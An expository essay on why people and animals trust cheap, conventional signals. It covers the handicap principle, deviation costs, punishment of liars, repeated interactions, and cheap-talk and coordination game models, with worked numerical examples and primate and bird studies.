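# Trust and Honesty in the Origin of Language

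## Why is it puzzling that people believe each other's words?

Language is the main way people tell each other things, and much of what anyone knows about the world came from someone else's words. But words are easy to fake. A speaker can say "There is a leopard by the river" just as easily when there is no leopard, and the sound of the word has no connection to the animal. A listener who believes such sentences is therefore easy to exploit. Evolutionary biologists would expect listeners in that position to stop paying attention. Speakers would then have no reason to talk, so by this reasoning language should never have started.

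Language did get started, and people mostly believe what they hear. How that became possible is a separate question from how humans acquired the throat, brain and grammar for speech. Researchers in biology, game theory, anthropology and linguistics study it, and they share a handful of terms.

### The terms

A signal is an act or trait of one individual that evolved, or is meant, to change another's behavior by conveying information. In *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, Searcy and Nowicki (2005) say human sweat probably falls outside this definition. Its chemicals lead mosquitoes to a meal, but sweat is unlikely to have evolved for that purpose, because the person sweating gains nothing from attracting them.

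A cheap signal costs its sender almost nothing to produce, whether it is true or false. A conventional signal has only a shared convention to connect it with its meaning. The test, according to Hurd (2010), in *Honest Signaling*, is whether two signals could in principle swap meanings. A raised thumb and a raised middle finger could, in some other culture. A toad's croak could not, because a small toad cannot produce a large toad's deep note. Most words are both cheap and conventional, which from the listener's side is the worst combination. (A peacock's display is the usual contrast. It is a costly signal, one that receivers believe because it is expensive, and more so for a bird that would be faking.)

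A sender and a receiver have a conflict of interest when the sender would gain if the receiver did something that is not best for the receiver. This happens even in families. A chick may get more food by begging as if it were starving, which is worse for parents who have other chicks to feed.

A way of behaving is an evolutionarily stable strategy if, once it is common, no rare alternative can outcompete it. We can test whether honesty is one by imagining a population of honest speakers and trusting listeners, adding a single liar, and working out whether the liar leaves more offspring than the others.

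### Why the good of the group is no answer

The natural reply to the puzzle is that language evolved because it is so useful. Dessalles (2020), in *Language*, lists more than a dozen works that call its advantages "obvious", including works by Noam Chomsky and Steven Pinker. Groups probably do better when their members share what they know.

But natural selection also acts on individuals *within* a group. A liar born into an honest group gets all the benefits of honest talk and also gains from lying. The liar leaves more offspring, so lying spreads, even if the group is worse off at every step. As the anthropologist Chris Knight writes in *Ritual/Speech Coevolution* (1998), "Evolution is blind and individualistic". Knight adds that larger benefits from cooperation would not solve the problem, since they only increase what a cheat can take without contributing.

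Biologists once explained behaviour by the good of the species. Searcy and Nowicki trace the change to the 1960s, when George Williams, William Hamilton and others attacked an explicit theory of selection between groups. Since the 1970s, they report, students of animal behaviour have thought almost entirely in terms of individuals. Dessalles grants that benefits to the group do affect evolution in some models, but objects that the effect is fairly weak and needs large differences between groups, whereas all human groups talk. The usefulness of language may well be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because someone still has to show why an honest individual does at least as well as a dishonest neighbour.

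### Display and whispering

In 1978 the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs applied this individual-level thinking to animal communication in general. They argued that signalling is better understood as one animal's attempt to manipulate another than as a way to keep both parties well informed. The ethologist Robert Hinde complained that they had set up a straw man, and Searcy and Nowicki think he had a point, at least about how Dawkins and Krebs quoted Nikolaas Tinbergen. In 1984 Krebs and Dawkins added the part of their argument that matters most for language, a prediction about what signals should look like.

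When senders and receivers have conflicting interests, senders that manipulate well leave more offspring, and so do receivers that resist manipulation. Each side's improvement puts pressure on the other, and signals grow louder, longer and more repetitive because modest ones no longer work. Noble (1999), in *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*, illustrates this with a dog that bares its teeth to scare off a rival without being ready to fight. Once bared teeth no longer scare rivals, the dog has to add growling, bristling and staring.

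When the sender and receiver share interests, the process runs in reverse. The receiver wants to be persuaded, so it responds to slight signals, and the sender can save energy. Krebs and Dawkins called the result "conspiratorial whispering". A honeybee telling its sisters where the nectar is, for example, doesn't need an exaggerated signal.

Speech seems designed for partners who trust each other, but human groups are full of rivalry, which gives their members every reason to be careful with each other. Like whispering, speech is quiet and quick, repeats very little by the standards of primate calls, and leaves a lot of decoding to the listener. Knight takes these features as evidence that speech was cooperative from its beginnings. Elsewhere in nature, the animals that use signals like this are mostly ones such as bees, which live with close relatives.

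Noble noticed that nobody had modelled the prediction formally, and did so. In the simulations, a sender knew something that a receiver did not, such as whether there was food, and could signal or keep quiet. The receiver could respond or ignore the signal. Noble let populations of 100 evolve for 500 generations under many combinations of gains and losses. In the basic versions, stable communication appeared only where both parties gained from it. Where their interests conflicted, there was no signalling apart from brief episodes near the boundary with shared interests, so no arms race of louder and louder signals developed. Costly signals appeared where both parties gained but the receiver gained only a little and needed convincing. Communication against the receiver's interest evolved only when Noble added something to hold receivers back, such as a separate reason to respond easily or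 a slower rate of mutation.

Hurd also lists animals that don't fit the prediction. Poisonous prey and their predators have little conflict of interest, since both are better off if the prey isn't eaten, yet the prey's warning signals are highly exaggerated. Animals about to fight have a lot of conflict, but some of their threats seem to be conventional and take little effort. So the quietness of speech is only suggestive evidence about its past. Noble's main result, that signalling generally lasts only if it benefits both sender and receiver, is more reliable here.

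### The clever chimpanzees

Knight imagines some unusually intelligent wild chimpanzees inventing a set of calls that they can produce at will, each with an agreed meaning. The calls take almost no effort to make, so using them to deceive is worthwhile even for a small gain, and soon many of the chimpanzees are doing it. Listeners who keep believing the calls keep losing out, until no one listens and the calls are useless to honest and dishonest chimpanzees alike.

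Some invented numbers, purely as an illustration, show how this works. Say that a listener gains 2 by acting on a true call and loses 6 by acting on a false one, while ignoring a call brings 0. If a fraction *p* of calls are true, the average result of acting on a call is

2*p* − 6(1 − *p*) = 8*p* − 6,

which is above zero only if *p* is more than 0.75. With 80% of calls true, a listener comes out 0.4 ahead per call. With 70% true, the listener loses 0.4 per call and would do better to be deaf.

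Suppose a sender gains 1 from a believed truth and 3 from a believed lie, in a population where 95% of calls are true and everyone listens. Liars do better than truth-tellers, so their share grows, and the share of true calls falls to 90%, then 80%. Nothing stops the decline at 75%. Below that level, individuals who ignore calls do better than those who listen, so listening dies out. Then neither truths nor lies benefit the sender.

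Honesty could not recover from there through one individual changing its behavior. A lone honest caller gains nothing, because nobody is listening. A lone listener, in a population where (say) 10% of calls are true, loses 5.2 on every call it acts on. Knight's threshold argument is that listening is worthwhile only if honest use is already common, and honest use brings no benefit until listening is worthwhile.

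In the example, the 75% threshold makes honest signalling hard to start, and the extra gain from lying makes it hard to maintain, even in a population that began above the threshold. Noble's simulations include a version of the second obstacle. When Noble changed the rules so that senders always wanted a positive response, whatever the facts, communication almost completely broke down.

Knight has two objections to the idea that listeners could keep speakers honest by never again listening to anyone who lies to them. Some apes seem clever enough to return favours and hold grudges in this way, yet they have no words. Human speech communities are also larger than anyone's circle of regular partners, so a liar can move from one gullible victim to the next. The objection about apes seems stronger, at least for the *origin* of language, since the first speakers may have lived in groups small enough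 for everyone to know who the liars were. Knight's own proposal is that collective ritual built the trust that words require.

According to Knight, the biologist Amotz Zahavi concluded from this sort of reasoning that animals' resistance to deception has always selected against conventional signals, with humans as the one puzzling exception. That is probably too strong. Hurd points to models in which receivers keep conventional signals honest by punishing bluffers, and to bird threats that seem to work this way.

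### Partial trust among monkeys

Real animals also live with a fair amount of deceit. The threshold in the illustration was high because a false call did three times as much damage as a true one did good. It equals the loss from a false call divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from a true one, so it falls when false calls do less harm. With alarm calls, for example, a needless dash for cover wastes a few seconds, but ignoring a real predator can be fatal. Hurd describes studies of birds in which the flock takes cover even though about half of the alarms are false and the sentry that raises a false one can grab the food the others leave behind. Hurd compares such receivers to people in a city where 5% of the $20 bills are counterfeit, who keep accepting the bills but treat each one as worth $19. Searcy and Nowicki call signals "honest on average" if they are reliable enough to be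 worth heeding despite some lies.

Vervet monkeys, the best-known case of this halfway trust, have different alarm calls for different predators. *Function and Intention in the Calls of Non-Human Primates* (Cheney and Seyfarth 1996) describes how vervets run into the trees when they hear a leopard alarm, and look up or run into bushes when they hear an eagle alarm. Recordings of the calls have the same effect when there is no predator nearby. However, vervets occasionally give these alarms deceptively, and hearers do not behave as if they trusted them completely. Knight quotes an earlier observation by Cheney and Seyfarth that vervets who hear an alarm scan the horizon, as though looking for further evidence from the caller and from elsewhere.

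The monkeys also learn to ignore unreliable alarms. When Cheney and Seyfarth repeatedly played one monkey's leopard alarm to another with no leopard around, the listener stopped responding. She still reacted strongly to the same caller's eagle alarm, so she had learned to distrust that caller only about leopards.

Deshpande, van de Waal and Zuberbühler (2023), in *Context-dependent alarm responses in wild vervet monkeys*, tested how context affects the monkeys' responses to alarm calls. Male vervets in South Africa bark in much the same way at ground predators and during fights with neighbouring groups. The researchers played each of eight wild females the same recorded bark twice, once during such a fight (from a safe distance) and once on a quiet day. On the quiet day, when nothing around them explained the bark, the females looked towards the hidden speaker for longer and spent more time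 scanning their surroundings. The researchers suggest that looking for more information could be a defence against deceptive alarms. The females could equally have been trying to locate a possible predator, and this small experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

A vervet monkey that hears a leopard alarm can look around and will often find out within seconds whether the call was true. Listeners can't check much of what people tell them by looking around, because it concerns last week, the next valley, or what somebody said in private.

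Knight also stresses that ape and monkey calls are closely tied to emotion and hard to produce without feeling the emotion, which is why other animals rely on them. When primates fool each other, they often fake behaviour that isn't normally taken as a message. In one well-known incident, a young baboon threatened by a group of adults stood up and stared into the distance as if it had seen a predator. The adults turned to look, and the young baboon got away. Cheney and Seyfarth similarly conclude that monkeys' calls inform others without the caller intending to. People, by contrast, rely on deliberate statements from speakers who want to be believed, which is the kind of signal a cautious primate ought to ignore.

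### Two puzzles

So far the question has been why speakers don't lie. People often confuse this with the separate question of why speakers give away useful information at all.

Noble sorts cases by what the sender and the receiver each gain or lose from a successful signal. When a lie succeeds, the sender gains and the receiver loses, so receivers should stop listening. If a sender honestly announces a small patch of rich food, the receiver gains a meal and the sender loses part of one, so senders should keep quiet. Noble counts both cases as conflicts of interest, and either is enough to end communication.

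Dessalles thinks most accounts of language have neglected the speaker's side. If a group pools what it knows, the member who benefits most is one who listens to everything and contributes nothing, since one person's silence barely reduces the shared knowledge. Evolution should therefore have produced a species of eager listeners who rarely speak. Instead, by the figures Dessalles cites, people speak about 16,000 words a day on average, and they compete for the chance to speak.

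Dessalles acknowledges that much conversation is about trifles, such as a third-division football team reaching the semi-finals of a national cup. The speaker loses little by sharing such news, but then it is hard to see why anybody listens. According to the abstract of *Human language*, a chapter on language as an evolutionary anomaly, nobody should give valuable information away for free or listen to information that has no value.

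The two puzzles may have different solutions. A penalty for lying, for instance, might keep speakers truthful, but it gives them no reason to speak, and the surest way to avoid the penalty is to say nothing. A desire to influence other people would explain why speakers are so keen to talk, but it would also give listeners good reason to be suspicious.

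## Can the threat of punishment keep cheap signals honest?

In 1975, Amotz Zahavi addressed the problem of lying by proposing that honest signals have to be wasteful, an idea that became known as the handicap principle. A peacock's train looks like a hindrance, and Zahavi argued that it works as a signal because it is wasteful. Only a male in excellent condition can survive such waste, so a peahen can trust the train as a sign of his condition.

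Biologists were doubtful until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model that seemed to prove Zahavi right. In Grafen's main example, a male's chance of survival is his quality (a number between 0 and 1) raised to the power of his advertising. Suppose two males, of quality 0.8 and 0.4, both raise their advertising from 1 to 2. The first male's chance of survival falls by a fifth, from 0.8 to 0.64, and the second's falls by more than half, from 0.4 to 0.16. Advertising attracts mates for both males, but it stops being worthwhile at a much lower level for the weaker one. The better males therefore advertise more, females can judge quality from the display, and every male who advertises lowers his own chance of survival. Számadó, Zachar and Penn, who want the handicap principle abandoned, write in *A general signalling theory* (2025) that it became the most common textbook explanation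 of honest signals.

This is bad news for words, which are cheap. If senders always have to pay for honesty in this way, speech can't be honest.

### Free honesty

Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001) showed in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* that the handicap principle is wrong about which cost keeps a sender honest. Honesty depends on the deviation cost, which is what the sender would lose by departing from the honest signal. That cost can be very high even if the honest signal itself costs nothing.

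Their simplest illustration is a toy model. A sender has a true quality *q* and sends a signal *s*, which amounts to claiming a quality of *s*. The cost of the signal is

*D*(*q*, *s*) = 0 if *s* ≤ *q*, and infinite if *s* > *q*.

A sender can claim any quality up to its true quality, *q*, at no cost, but claiming more is fatal. Senders benefit from seeming better than they are, so each claims exactly *q*, the highest quality it can safely claim. Every signal is then honest, and a biologist who measured the costs of signalling in this population would find none. The biologist could easily miss the threat of death that keeps the senders honest.

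Real costs don't jump from zero to infinity, but a smooth curve can do the same job. Let *B*(*q*, *s*) be the benefit to a sender of quality *q* when receivers believe its quality is *s*. Honesty is stable if *B* − *D* is highest when *s* = *q*. At that point the two curves must have the same slope:

∂*D*/∂*s* = ∂*B*/∂*s* at *s* = *q*.

The condition fixes how fast the cost is rising at the honest signal, but it limits very little how much cost has built up by then. The cost curve can stay close to zero almost all the way to the honest signal and then bend sharply upwards. Lachmann and colleagues built curves like this for Grafen's model and for Charles Godfray's well-known model of begging chicks. Both models had seemed to show that honesty must be costly, but with the new curves it has almost no cost.

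But something has to produce the sharp bend. If the main danger of begging is that the noise attracts predators, a full chick runs the same risk as a hungry one, and honest begging will still be dangerous. For language, we need to find something that makes the penalty rise steeply just where a speaker starts to exaggerate.

### Peacocks and sparrows

Other individuals can produce that bend by punishing exaggeration. Male sparrows have black bibs, and males with larger bibs tend to win disputes. Growing a slightly larger bib takes very few resources, so a weak sparrow could apparently pass itself off as a strong one. But other sparrows attack birds whose bibs exaggerate their strength. Lachmann and colleagues admit that the sparrow evidence is "somewhat contentious". Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues give a second example in *Honest signalling made simple*. The broken pattern of spots on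 a paper wasp's face indicates how well the wasp fights, and other wasps are more aggressive toward weak wasps with the markings of strong ones.

Peahens can't punish a peacock for a false signal, because his genetic quality shows up only later, in the health and fertility of his offspring, when it is too late. A sparrow that doubts a rival's bib can move closer or, at worst, start a fight. Lachmann and colleagues therefore predict that animals will use conventional signals where their interests coincide or where receivers can verify the claim, and costly signals elsewhere.

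They expect people to follow the same pattern, using costly signals in one-off encounters, on matters nobody can verify, and when the benefit of lying outweighs the likely punishment. Their example of a costly human signal is conspicuous spending by the rich. The prediction seems only partly right. People constantly make claims that no listener can check, and Cronk (2005), in *The application of animal signaling theory to human phenomena*, gives the example of warnings about an unpleasant afterlife. Cronk suggests that our ability to make claims that are difficult or dangerous to test may be why human communication seems so much more deceitful than animal communication. So verifiability may be a better guide to which words deserve belief than to when people will use words.

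Punishment by receivers has another advantage over relying on signals that are hard to produce. If a signal is hard to produce, natural selection favours senders who find an easier way to make it, which can eventually make the signal unreliable. Senders have no such control over a penalty that receivers impose. But receivers punish what they *think* the sender claimed, so an honest sparrow whose bib looks bigger than it is may still have to fight. Selection should therefore favour clear, precise signals when receivers impose the penalty, and Lachmann and colleagues think this helps explain why language can be so exact.

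### Used cars and goats

A human example is a dealer selling a car that does 20 miles to the gallon. If the dealer says 30, the buyer will be angry on finding out, and might sue, start a fight or ruin the dealer's reputation. If the dealer says 10, the buyer probably won't mind, although 10 is just as far from the truth. The penalty rises steeply for claims above the true figure and stays flat for claims below it, much as in the toy model. Listeners in this example punish only the false statements that harm them or benefit the speaker, so they are enforcing something narrower than truthfulness.

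Punishment by listeners also solves a problem that arises as soon as speakers combine words. Suppose a language has six words: "goat", "rabbit", "apple", "one", "two" and "three". Someone uses it to ask a fairly sympathetic relative for food, naming the item and then the number, so there are nine possible requests. If honesty depends on how hard each word is to produce, "two" has to be hard enough to stop a person who needs one goat from saying "goat, two".

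Suppose, for illustration, that a second goat is worth 10 to someone who doesn't need it, and a second apple is worth 1 to someone who does. To stop people from asking for goats they don't need, "two" must cost at least 10 more than "one". But then nobody would use "two" to get a second apple worth only 1, so "apple, two" becomes useless even for people who need two apples. As a result, no set of costs for the separate words lets people use all nine requests honestly.

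Whatever deters lying has to depend on the whole sentence. Vocal effort doesn't, since saying "two" takes about as much effort after "goat" as after "apple". A listener, however, understands the full request before reacting, and can resent being asked for two goats without minding a request for two apples. Lachmann and colleagues conclude that signals had to be kept honest by listeners' reactions, as the sparrow's are, before anyone could build sentences out of words. I find this the most convincing part of their case because it applies however the first words arose.

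### How large the threat must be

Punishment deters a lie only if the expected penalty is larger than the gain. Suppose a lie is worth 5 to the speaker, who keeps the 5 whatever happens, and listeners catch one such lie in five. With a penalty of *P*, the average result of lying is

5 − *P*/5,

which is below zero only if *P* is more than 25. The penalty has to be over five times what the lie is worth, because four lies in five go unpunished. If listeners caught only one lie in fifty, it would have to exceed 250. That is why verifiability matters so much: for a claim that hardly anyone can check, even a savage punishment may be too weak.

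Listeners can also punish a liar by not believing them any more. Say that being believed is worth 1 to a speaker at each meeting, that a lie brings 5 on top of that, and that a listener who discovers a lie never believes the speaker again. After each meeting there is a probability *w* that the two will meet again. The liar then gives up

*w* + *w*² + *w*³ + … = *w*/(1 − *w*),

which is more than 5 only if *w* is more than five sixths. In other words, the speaker must expect more than five further meetings. If the listener discovers only one lie in five, the speaker must expect more than 25, which requires *w* to be above 25/26, or about 96%. This kind of punishment could work well between neighbours, but it is no use against a stranger passing through.

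### Monkeys that meet again

The model in *Cheap talk when interests conflict* (Silk, Kaldor and Boyd, 2000) also relies on repeated meetings. Earlier models had shown that cheap signals could stay honest despite a conflict of interest if both sides cared enough about coordinating. Silk, Kaldor and Boyd removed any interest in coordination and found that cheap, honest signals could still evolve if the same individuals kept interacting.

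They also presented evidence that female rhesus macaques use quiet, honest calls to smooth their dealings with each other when their interests conflict. They interpret the calls as a signal that the caller means no harm. Whitham (2007), in *The grunt and girney vocalizations of free-ranging female rhesus macaques*, tested this against other explanations, including that the calls merely reflect excitement. Among the 19 females Whitham followed, calling increased sharply once infants were born, as one might expect if babies excite them.

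*Strategic Use of Affiliative Vocalizations by Wild Female Baboons* (Silk, Seyfarth and Cheney, 2016) reports a much larger set of observations from Botswana, covering 12,263 occasions on which one adult female baboon approached another. The approaching female grunted 28% of the time. Females that approached in silence were about eight times as likely to become aggressive as those that grunted, so the grunt was a fairly reliable sign of peaceful intentions. Females rarely fought with their mothers and daughters, and were half as likely to grunt to them as to unrelated females. They grunted to their sisters about as often as to unrelated females, and sisters who fought more also grunted more.

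The baboons, too, grunted far more when the other female had a young infant. But excitement or nervousness can't easily explain why they grunted more to lower-ranking females, who were less of a threat to them. The grunts seem to reassure a partner who has reason to be unsure.

Calls that take little effort can therefore be reliable between animals that don't fully trust each other. It is much less clear whether the threat of losing credibility keeps them reliable, because the baboon study did not test what happens to a female that grunts and then attacks. Cheney notes in *Extent and limits of cooperation in animals* that we don't know whether animals keep track of favours given and received, or use memories of past cooperation to anticipate what a partner will do. The monkeys may have a simpler reason to be honest, since a female who wants to groom another or handle her baby gains nothing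 by frightening her away.

### Punishing lies that nobody catches

*Honesty through repeated interactions* (Rich and Zollman, 2015) points out that the model by Silk, Kaldor and Boyd assumes receivers find out afterwards whether a signal was true, but often they can't. For example, a parent bird that feeds a begging chick doesn't learn whether the chick was hungry.

In Rich and Zollman's own model, the parent only needs to notice how often the chick begs. Suppose a chick is truly hungry 30% of the time, and the parent stops responding to any chick that begs more often than that. Only a limited number of the chick's requests will work, and food helps it more when it is hungry, so it does best to beg only then. It begs honestly even if begging takes no effort and carries no risk, and even if the parent never detects a lie.

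The parent has to set the limit correctly, though. If it tolerates begging 40% of the time, the chick will beg whenever it is hungry and also on one in seven of the occasions when it isn't, so a quarter of its requests will be false. Villagers who know roughly how often leopards come near could similarly stop listening to someone who reports one every evening, without checking any particular report. This would work less well for most conversation, because listeners have little idea how often a speaker should have surprising news.

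### What remains of the handicap principle

*Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) extended the 2001 result by deriving a general formula for the costs that make honesty stable when one individual signals to another. One term is the cost of the signal to an honest sender, and other terms determine whether changing the signal would leave the sender worse off. Honesty can be stable whether the first term is positive, zero or negative. A negative cost means that the signal benefits its sender whatever the receiver does.

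Számadó and colleagues attribute the different answer from Grafen's model to two assumptions that models of this kind usually make: that stronger signals always burden the sender more, and that the lowest-quality senders bear no burden. Together, these assumptions rule out honest signals that are harmless or beneficial to the sender. The peacock is also a poor example of a handicap, since studies they cite found that the train doesn't hinder movement and that males with longer trains take off faster.

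*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, by Számadó and others, compared the two explanations directly in an experiment with human participants. According to a summary by Számadó, Zachar and Penn, people signalled honestly in every version where high- and low-quality senders faced suitably different trade-offs, whether the honest signal was costly, free or profitable. Costs to honest senders therefore could not explain their honesty.

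A sender faces a trade-off when it can gain more of one thing, such as mating success, only by giving up some of another, such as survival. Signals reveal quality when good and poor senders face different trade-offs and so do best with different signals. Punishment is one way to create that difference, and deception should become common when the difference disappears. An animal close to death may put all its remaining energy into a last sexual display because it has no future to protect. The speaker in the earlier example who will never meet the listener again is in a similar position.

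Chisausky and colleagues, who include Carl Bergstrom from the 2001 paper, agree that the handicap *principle* is false, because honest signals don't have to be costly. But they defend a more modest handicap *hypothesis*, which holds that some signals are honest because they cost dishonest senders more, and that honest senders of these signals also bear some cost. In their view, honest signals range from cost-free to costly, depending on the shape of the cost curve. Much of this disagreement is about terminology. Both sides accept that the cost of cheating is what matters and that an honest signal can be cost-free, and an explanation of honest speech needs nothing more from the theory.

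### Who does the punishing?

Lachmann and colleagues describe their account of language as only a sketch. One of the two things they say it lacks is a formal model in which arbitrary signals acquire meanings and social enforcement keeps them stable. Wang and Steels later made some progress towards such a model in *Self-interested agents can bootstrap symbolic communication if they punish cheaters*. In their simulations, agents with a reason to deceive each other still developed shared names for things, as long as they punished cheats.

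The other missing piece is an explanation of why individuals would keep punishing liars. Suing a car dealer takes money, and fighting one is dangerous. Suppose that a punisher loses 3 points by punishing a liar, but the punishment discourages further lies and so saves each of the group's ten members, including the punisher, 1 point. The group gains 7 points overall, but the punisher ends up 2 points worse off, while each bystander is 1 point better off. The bystanders are second-order free-riders because they benefit from punishment but leave others to do it. They will leave more offspring than the punishers, so punishment should die out, and honesty with it. The group could punish the bystanders too, but whoever did so would also bear a loss.

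The problem remains even when everyone is honest. With nobody to punish, punishers do just as well as everyone else, but no better. Their numbers can dwindle by chance, unnoticed, until there are too few of them to deter the next liar.

Punishing a dishonest signaler sometimes benefits the punisher. A sparrow that attacks a bluffer is fighting a weak rival and may win some food. Refusing to believe a liar can also benefit the listener, but not always. In the earlier chimpanzee example, calls were still worth heeding when one in five was false, so a listener who ignored such a caller forever would lose useful information. If callers expect listeners to start believing them again for this reason, they have less to fear from lying.

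Private distrust also doesn't answer Knight's objection that a liar can move on to new victims. If thirty people each stop trusting the liar only after being cheated once, a lie worth 5 can bring in 150 before nobody believes the liar. Moving on might be harder if groups were hard to join, and victims could stop the liar much sooner by warning others. But a warning takes time and may start a quarrel, and most of the benefit goes to people who haven't been cheated yet, so each victim has a reason to leave the warning to someone else.

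## Is a shared interest in coordination enough to make talk honest?

People don't have to punish liars when nobody gains by lying. Two hunters who want to meet at the same waterhole, for example, have no reason to mislead each other about which waterhole they are going to. In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis described a simple game of this kind, which also shows how a signal that starts with no meaning can acquire one.

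### One if by land

*Primates, Cephalopods, and the Evolution of Communication* (Godfrey-Smith, 2018) retells a story from the American Revolution that fits Lewis's game well. The sexton of a Boston church could see which way the British were coming. He showed one lantern if they came by land and two if by sea. Paul Revere could see only the lanterns, and had to act on them.

In Lewis's signalling game, the world is in one of several states. The sender sees the state and sends a signal, and the receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Each state has one right act. If the receiver chooses it, both players get 1, and otherwise both get 0. The signals have no meaning at the start. One lantern for land and two for sea works perfectly, but so does the reverse, as long as both players use the same code. Lewis called any code that works perfectly a signalling system.

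Lewis's players were rational people who understood the game. Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, describes what happens when players don't reason and successful strategies spread through a population. A signalling system is evolutionarily stable, because a lone individual who departs from the code does worse. Senders who always send the same signal and receivers who ignore it are also in equilibrium, but a weaker one, because individuals who try something else lose nothing and can persist. With two equally common states, almost every starting mix of strategies evolves into a signalling system. Knight's chimpanzees needed honest calls to be common before listening was worthwhile, but when interests coincide, a haphazard mix of behaviour is usually enough for signalling to develop.

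A shared interest in coordination isn't always enough. If the British came by land 90% of the time, Revere could ignore the lanterns, always prepare for a land attack, and usually be right. A population can get stuck ignoring signals in this way. When there are three states to signal, it can also get stuck with a code that uses the same signal for two of them.

The problem gets worse if signaling and paying attention even slightly reduce the players' payoffs. In one of Skyrms's examples, the rarer of two states occurs a third of the time, sending the signal for it lowers the sender's payoff by 0.3, and paying attention lowers the receiver's by 0.1. With a working code, each player would average 0.9. If the receiver always prepares for the more common state and the sender sends only the other signal, which carries no penalty, each averages about 0.67. But the first sender to signal the rarer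 state loses payoff on a signal that receivers ignore, and the first receiver to pay attention loses payoff and learns nothing. The worse arrangement is therefore evolutionarily stable, even though neither player has any reason to lie.

### A little exaggeration

Interests rarely coincide exactly. Economists call signals that take little effort to send "cheap talk", and *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains its limits with a job applicant, Sally, and a company, Rayco, that has a demanding job and an easy one. If high ability would make Sally bored in the easy job, and low ability would make her miserable in the demanding one, she will tell Rayco the truth about her ability. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, Rayco learns nothing from what she says.

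Now suppose Sally wants Rayco to think she is slightly better than she is, but not so much better that she ends up with work she can't do. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that some honest talk can survive this temptation to exaggerate, as long as it is vague. Precise claims don't stay honest, because if Rayco subtracts a few points from Sally's claim, Sally can raise it by the same amount.

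Let Sally's ability *t* be anywhere from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Rayco chooses a level of responsibility *y* and loses (*y* − *t*)², so it wants *y* to match her ability. Sally loses (*y* − *t* − *b*)², so she wants *y* to be higher than her ability by *b*. Suppose she says only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at *a*. Rayco's best response is the middle of the range she names, which is *a*/2 for "low" and (1 + *a*)/2 for "high". If her ability is exactly *a*, she must find the two responses equally good, so her ideal level, *a* + *b*, has to lie halfway between them:

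*a* + *b* = ½[*a*/2 + (1 + *a*)/2], which gives *a* = ½ − 2*b*.

With *b* = 0.1, the line falls at 0.3, and Rayco responds with 0.15 or 0.65. A Sally of ability 0.25 would like to exaggerate a little and get 0.35. But saying "high" would get her 0.65, which is further from 0.35 than 0.15 is, so she truthfully says "low".

The same reasoning works for more than two messages. Each range has to be 4*b* wider than the one below it, so the claims get vaguer towards the top, where Sally is tempted to place herself. With *N* ranges, the extra widths add up to

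4*b*(1 + 2 + … + (*N* − 1)) = 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*,

and this must be less than 1 for all the ranges to fit. A bias of 0.01 leaves room for seven messages, 0.05 for three and 0.1 for two. At 0.25 or more there is only one, which is the same as saying nothing.

Nobody has to check Sally's claims or punish her for this to work. However, there is always another equilibrium, in which Rayco ignores her and she may as well babble. Farrell and Rabin think this is absurd for people who share a language, because listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker wants them to believe it. That is a good answer for job interviews, but the first speakers had no usual meanings. They would have needed something like the gradual process Skyrms describes.

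### How much disagreement can talk survive?

Sally always wants a bit more than Rayco does, which is a simple pattern of disagreement. In *Communication and Common Interest*, Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013) studied disagreements of every pattern. They took games with three states and three acts and compared how the sender and receiver ranked the acts in each state. Their measure, *C*, is in effect the share of pairs of acts, across all states, that the two rank in the same order. It is 1 if their rankings are identical in every state and 0 if they are exactly reversed in every state.

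Godfrey-Smith and Martínez generated 1,500 games with random payoffs at each level of *C* and searched for equilibria in which the receiver used information from the sender's signals. The share of games with such an equilibrium rose steadily with *C*, and it was slightly above zero even when *C* was 0.

One of their examples, with three equally likely states, shows how this can happen. In the first state, the sender's favourite act gives the sender 6 and the receiver 0, and the receiver's favourite does the opposite. A compromise gives each of them 5. The sender uses the same signal every time the first state occurs and half the time in the second state, where the receiver would get nothing from its first-state favourite. On getting this signal, the receiver averages 4 if it tries to exploit the sender by choosing that act and about 4.7 if it compromises. It therefore compromises, so the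 sender's ambiguity protects them both. Distinguishing the three states perfectly would take 1.58 bits, and the signals in this example convey 0.67 bits.

*C* does not reflect the compromise that is good for both players, because it is based on their rankings, which suggest total conflict. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez also found examples under a stricter measure that accounts for such compromises, but they do not claim to have found any in games where one player's gain is always the other's loss. The equilibrium in this example is fragile, because the receiver could do just as well by always choosing the compromise act, and then no information would get through.

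These possibilities seem to arise only rarely through evolution. In *Common Interest and Signaling Games* (2015), Martínez and Godfrey-Smith let populations evolve from 1,000 random starting points in each game. Communication again became more common as *C* rose. At *C* = 0 it was rare, and no population settled into a stable code. Senders and receivers often cycled through strategies, with each side adjusting to exploit the other's last adjustment. With mutation added, communication at *C* = 0 disappeared entirely. So partial agreement can support partly honest talk, but the exceptions at zero agreement are too fragile to be the basis of a language.

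### "I will hunt stag"

Speakers also talk about what they are going to do. A promise to join a hunt may be worthless, even when both hunters gain if they agree on a plan. The game theorist Robert Aumann gave an example of this in 1990, which Farrell and Rabin present with two hunters, Artemis and Calliope. In each cell of the table, Artemis's payoff comes first.

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
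|---|---|---|
| **Artemis hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis hunts rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Artemis and Calliope do best by hunting the stag together. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing, while the other has all the rabbits to herself. Suppose Artemis says, "I will hunt stag." If she means it, she wants Calliope to believe her, because she will get 9 instead of 0. If she secretly plans to hunt rabbits, she still wants Calliope to believe her, because she will get 8 instead of 7. She would say the same thing in both cases, so Aumann concluded that Calliope learns nothing from her words.

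Calliope also needs a lot of convincing. If *p* is the probability that Artemis will hunt stag, Calliope should join her only if

9*p* > 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* must be above 7/8.

Farrell and Rabin call a message self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. They call it self-committing if, once the listener believes it, the speaker has a reason to carry it out. "I will hunt stag" is self-committing but not self-signalling. According to *Language and Coordination Games* (Lo 2007), Joseph Farrell thought that listeners should believe a self-committing statement, but Aumann thought it also had to be self-signalling.

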